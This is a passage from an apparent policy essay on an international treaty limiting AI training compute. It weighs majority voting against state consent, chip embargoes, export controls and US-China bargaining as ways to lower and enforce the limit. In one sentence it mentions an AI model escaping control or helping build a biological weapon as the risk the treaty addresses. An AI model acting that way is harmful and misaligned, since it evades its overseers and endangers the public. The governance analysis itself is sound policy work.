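If the cut passes the Montreal test with 47 votes, the United States and China must enforce a limit they voted against. In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, Helfer (2007) calls an obligation nonconsensual if the state has not accepted that particular obligation, even if it accepted the process that produced it. He does not accept the usual defence that states consent in advance by joining, and cites the international lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction".

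Tomuschat's objection is weaker if the treaty spells out what a majority may change and by how much. A government that ratified a compute limit knowing it would fall has agreed to something fairly specific, but it may not have expected a tenfold cut in a single vote. If the treaty let a majority divide the limit by no more than three each year, as suggested earlier, the limit would not reach 10^24 FLOP until the third annual cut, and a host that opposed the cuts would have time to argue against them or leave the treaty.

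Helfer worries mainly about whether states will comply. When every state must consent, many states whose cooperation matters stay out, which he calls a participation deficit. Rules that bind without consent can reduce this deficit, but they may worsen the "compliance deficit" because international law has little power to coerce a state that decides to break them. An outvoted state becomes more likely to defect as the loss of sovereignty grows relative to the benefits of complying.

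He argues that states can avoid this tradeoff when a problem's structure makes compliance each state's best choice. A compute limit might meet that condition if every host feared uncontrolled AI more than falling behind, but not if each preferred to keep training whatever the others did. The six votes against the cut are some evidence of the second case, but a government may also vote no because it expects its rivals to cheat. Reliable inspections could then change its interest as well as its vote.

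*Against Consent* (Guzman 2011) challenges the conventional commitment to state consent. If every state must agree, a change can pass only when it leaves each of them at least as well off, or when the winners compensate the losers. Here the largest loser is also the richest party, and most of the 45 supporters could not afford to pay it. Under this rule, the cut would fail even if the harm it prevented were much greater than the cost to American developers. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether the harm is greater.

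### States that share the risk but host no compute

The 41 supporters without large data centres complain that several of the rules give them little or no say, even though a model that escaped control, or that helped someone make a biological weapon, could harm their citizens wherever it was trained.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that an institution can be legitimate without each state's consent to each rule. It must not take part in serious injustice, must do more good than the feasible alternatives, and must generally follow its own procedures and purposes. It must also give outsiders enough information to challenge its decisions. Buchanan and Keohane still require the continuing consent of democratic states, since those governments answer to their own citizens.

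By that standard, a compute treaty that could never lower its limit would fare badly, because it would do less good every year. But the American vote would also count for more than China's, because the United States is a democracy. That would not give the United States a veto over each decision, and many of the cut's supporters would presumably be democracies too. Persistent American opposition would still weaken the institution's claim to rule, particularly if the institution had not published the efficiency measurements behind the cut.

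The burden on the outvoted hosts remains a serious objection. With 47 states in favour, the six consenting hosts have 9% of the compute and the four dissenting ones have 91%. The separate vote of hosts was meant to protect the states that bear the burden of a cut, but it gives them little protection here. A treaty could also require that the hosts in favour have at least 20% of the compute. If the United States has 75% and China 15%, they could then block a cut together, but neither could do so alone. If the ratio between them is 16 to 1, all the hosts except the United States would have only about 15%, so the United States could again block a cut alone.

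Giving the hosts their veto might not protect other states from domination either. Krisch (2017) writes in *The Decay of Consent* that critics have long attacked the consent-based order for ignoring inequalities between states, conflicting with democracy and human rights, and obstructing effective action. When formal lawmaking stalls, powerful governments can cooperate informally instead, as the main suppliers did when Russia blocked new export controls. If the United States and China defeated the cut and later settled on a limit between themselves, that limit might work quite well, but the other 58 parties would have had no say in it.

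### Making the limit easier to lower than to raise

A treaty could let 40 of the 60 parties lower the limit, but require both 40 parties and a majority of the hosts to raise it. The proposed cut would then pass by 45 votes to 15. To reverse it, the 15 opponents, who already include a majority of the hosts, would need 25 more votes.

The best argument for making cuts easier to pass than increases is that a fixed limit permits more capable models as algorithms improve. A rule that treats cuts and increases alike therefore favours the states that want such models.

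Host states could expect a majority with little to lose to keep lowering the limit, and even an obvious mistake to be very hard to undo. Some would refuse to join. Others would bargain for a much higher starting limit to protect themselves against later cuts, so the treaty might go several years without effectively restraining training before the easier procedure had achieved anything.

Lower limits are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking newly made chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls, because smaller sites can then exceed it. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them, and hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner.

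A majority could therefore vote to lower the limit to a level that inspectors cannot check. A host would have good reason to oppose such a cut. The treaty could allow the easier procedure only after its inspectors certify that they can detect violations of the new limit. A host would then have a motive to obstruct the inspectors, so certification should not require the consent of the inspected state.

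A narrower version of the rule seems easier to defend. Forty parties could lower the limit by as much as training efficiency had improved since the last change, while a deeper cut would also need a majority of the hosts. If efficiency tripled each year, the forty parties could make the proposed tenfold cut on their own after 25 months. But estimates of efficiency vary so widely that disputes over the size of a cut would turn into disputes over how to measure efficiency, and developers hold most of the evidence.

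### Withholding chips from an outvoted host

Suppose the reversed default has made the cut binding and an outvoted host ignores it. The other parties could refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a supply chain with very few companies at the critical points:

| Product | Main suppliers | Based in |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
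| Advanced logic chips and their packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States |

The paper concludes that governments could track new chips from the factory to the data centre and, in the worst case, halt production. It assesses only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles.

An embargo does not affect the chips a host already has. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count that attributes 1.12 million chips to China. If those are comparable to H100s, that is more than a hundred times the number a developer needs to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in twelve days. Withholding chips would slow the growth of China's AI industry and penalize defiance, but it could not physically prevent the prohibited run.

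Governments already attach conditions to chip sales. Esposito and Sergi (2026) report in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* that the United States agreed in January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, with conditions. A third party in the United States had to test each shipment, each shipment carried a 25% tariff, and total volume could not exceed half of domestic American sales. A buyer can also turn down a conditional offer, and the Chinese government reportedly planned to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances.

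A treaty could require compliance with the current compute limit as a condition of a similar licence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has recommended sorting countries into tiers for chip exports and using access to chips as leverage. Parties to a compute treaty could reserve the best tier for states that had adopted the latest limit and admitted inspectors. This might work well on the four small hosts in the example, which have little compute and would want to buy more.

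If such conditions induced a state to ratify a cut, Helfer would still class the result as consensual because his definition is based on formal acceptance. He applies it even to treaties that Eastern European countries had to ratify to join the European Union. A government facing the loss of its chip supply might not consider its ratification consensual.

The American rule of November 2026 shows how hard it is to close every route to computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, it requires licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also requires a data-centre operator abroad to get a licence before renting Chinese companies more computing power than the equivalent of about 800 H100s. Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed there, pointed out that this limit does not apply inside the United States, so Chinese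 companies could rent chips in Virginia.

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 800 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks, though they are far too few to train a leading model quickly. A rental cap designed to keep China behind the United States would therefore be too loose to enforce the lower limit in the example. The cap would have to be lowered along with the treaty limit or replaced by checks on what customers do with the chips.

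### Salib's proposal to bargain with China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. The most obvious way to carry out that threat would be to restrict China's access to chips.

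The proposal assumes that the United States wants the limit. If the United States switched to supporting the cut in the example, 46 parties with 83% of the compute would be in favor. That is just short of the 85% required under weighted voting, and the supporters would include only five of the ten hosts, not the majority required under the Montreal test. If the threat then persuaded China, the supporters would have 98% of the compute and six hosts. The cut would then pass under every rule in the table of results except unanimity, so pressure on one government might achieve more than any redesign of the voting rules.

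China may have less to fear from the threat as its own chip industry grows. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share fell from 34% to 21%. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strictly enforcing American controls would double the US lead in available compute in 2027, from 6 times China's to 12 times. By 2030, the US could have 17 times China's compute if China struggled to expand chip production, or only 5 times if the expansion went well. The threat is probably strongest in the next few years, so a treaty that relied on it would later need another means of enforcement.

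China can also retaliate. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* notes that Trump backed down in 2025 after China retaliated effectively in their trade war. The American government has also been divided over chips. Bessent spent months pushing for the November rule against advisers who were wary of economic conflict with Beijing, according to the L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. This discretion helps a negotiator make concessions quickly, but it also gives China reason to doubt that any threat or promise will last.

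Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that important technology leaks to China despite current chip controls, which also reduce American companies' incentive to invest. A government that already struggles to enforce its controls would find it harder to credibly threaten tighter ones.

Sources also disagree about whether the United States needs a deal at all. The introductory blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely 2026) argues that a one-sided slowdown does not work. The ChinaTalk article on a possible American slowdown concludes that it could work, since limits on American developers' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute reduces capability less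 than one might expect.

If that is right, the United States could adopt the lower limit without waiting for China, and fear of being overtaken would be a weaker reason to vote against it. But this depends partly on China remaining short of chips. A deal obtained by threatening to restrict China's chip supply would presumably require the United States not to restrict it, so the two strategies are difficult to combine.

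### When the chip suppliers oppose the cut

In the original example, the United States votes against the cut, so the country most able to enforce the cut is also the one defying it. Salib's threat is then useless, and the supporters would have to pressure Washington themselves.

If the Netherlands and South Korea supported the cut, they could withhold lithography machines and most high-bandwidth memory, and American companies would struggle to expand without these. But ASML's machines contain American parts, which the United States could restrict in return. Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia designs, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. It also might not be a party to the treaty, because few governments recognise it as a state. Esposito and Sergi note that American subsidies have supported new factories by TSMC in Arizona and Samsung in Texas, which will gradually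 make the United States less dependent on plants abroad.

An embargo would take years to have much effect, because the United States already has most of the world's AI chips. Meanwhile, the supporters' own developers would lose access to American designs, and their companies might lose access to American models. Few governments would accept those losses to enforce a limit their largest ally had openly rejected.

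The United States could use chips more effectively to oppose the treaty than the others could to support it. If two hosts had changed sides, the United States would need to win back only one of them to defeat the cut under the present Montreal test. Delaying an export licence for a single data centre might be enough, and the host's government could explain its reversal to the other parties by saying it had come to doubt the efficiency estimates.
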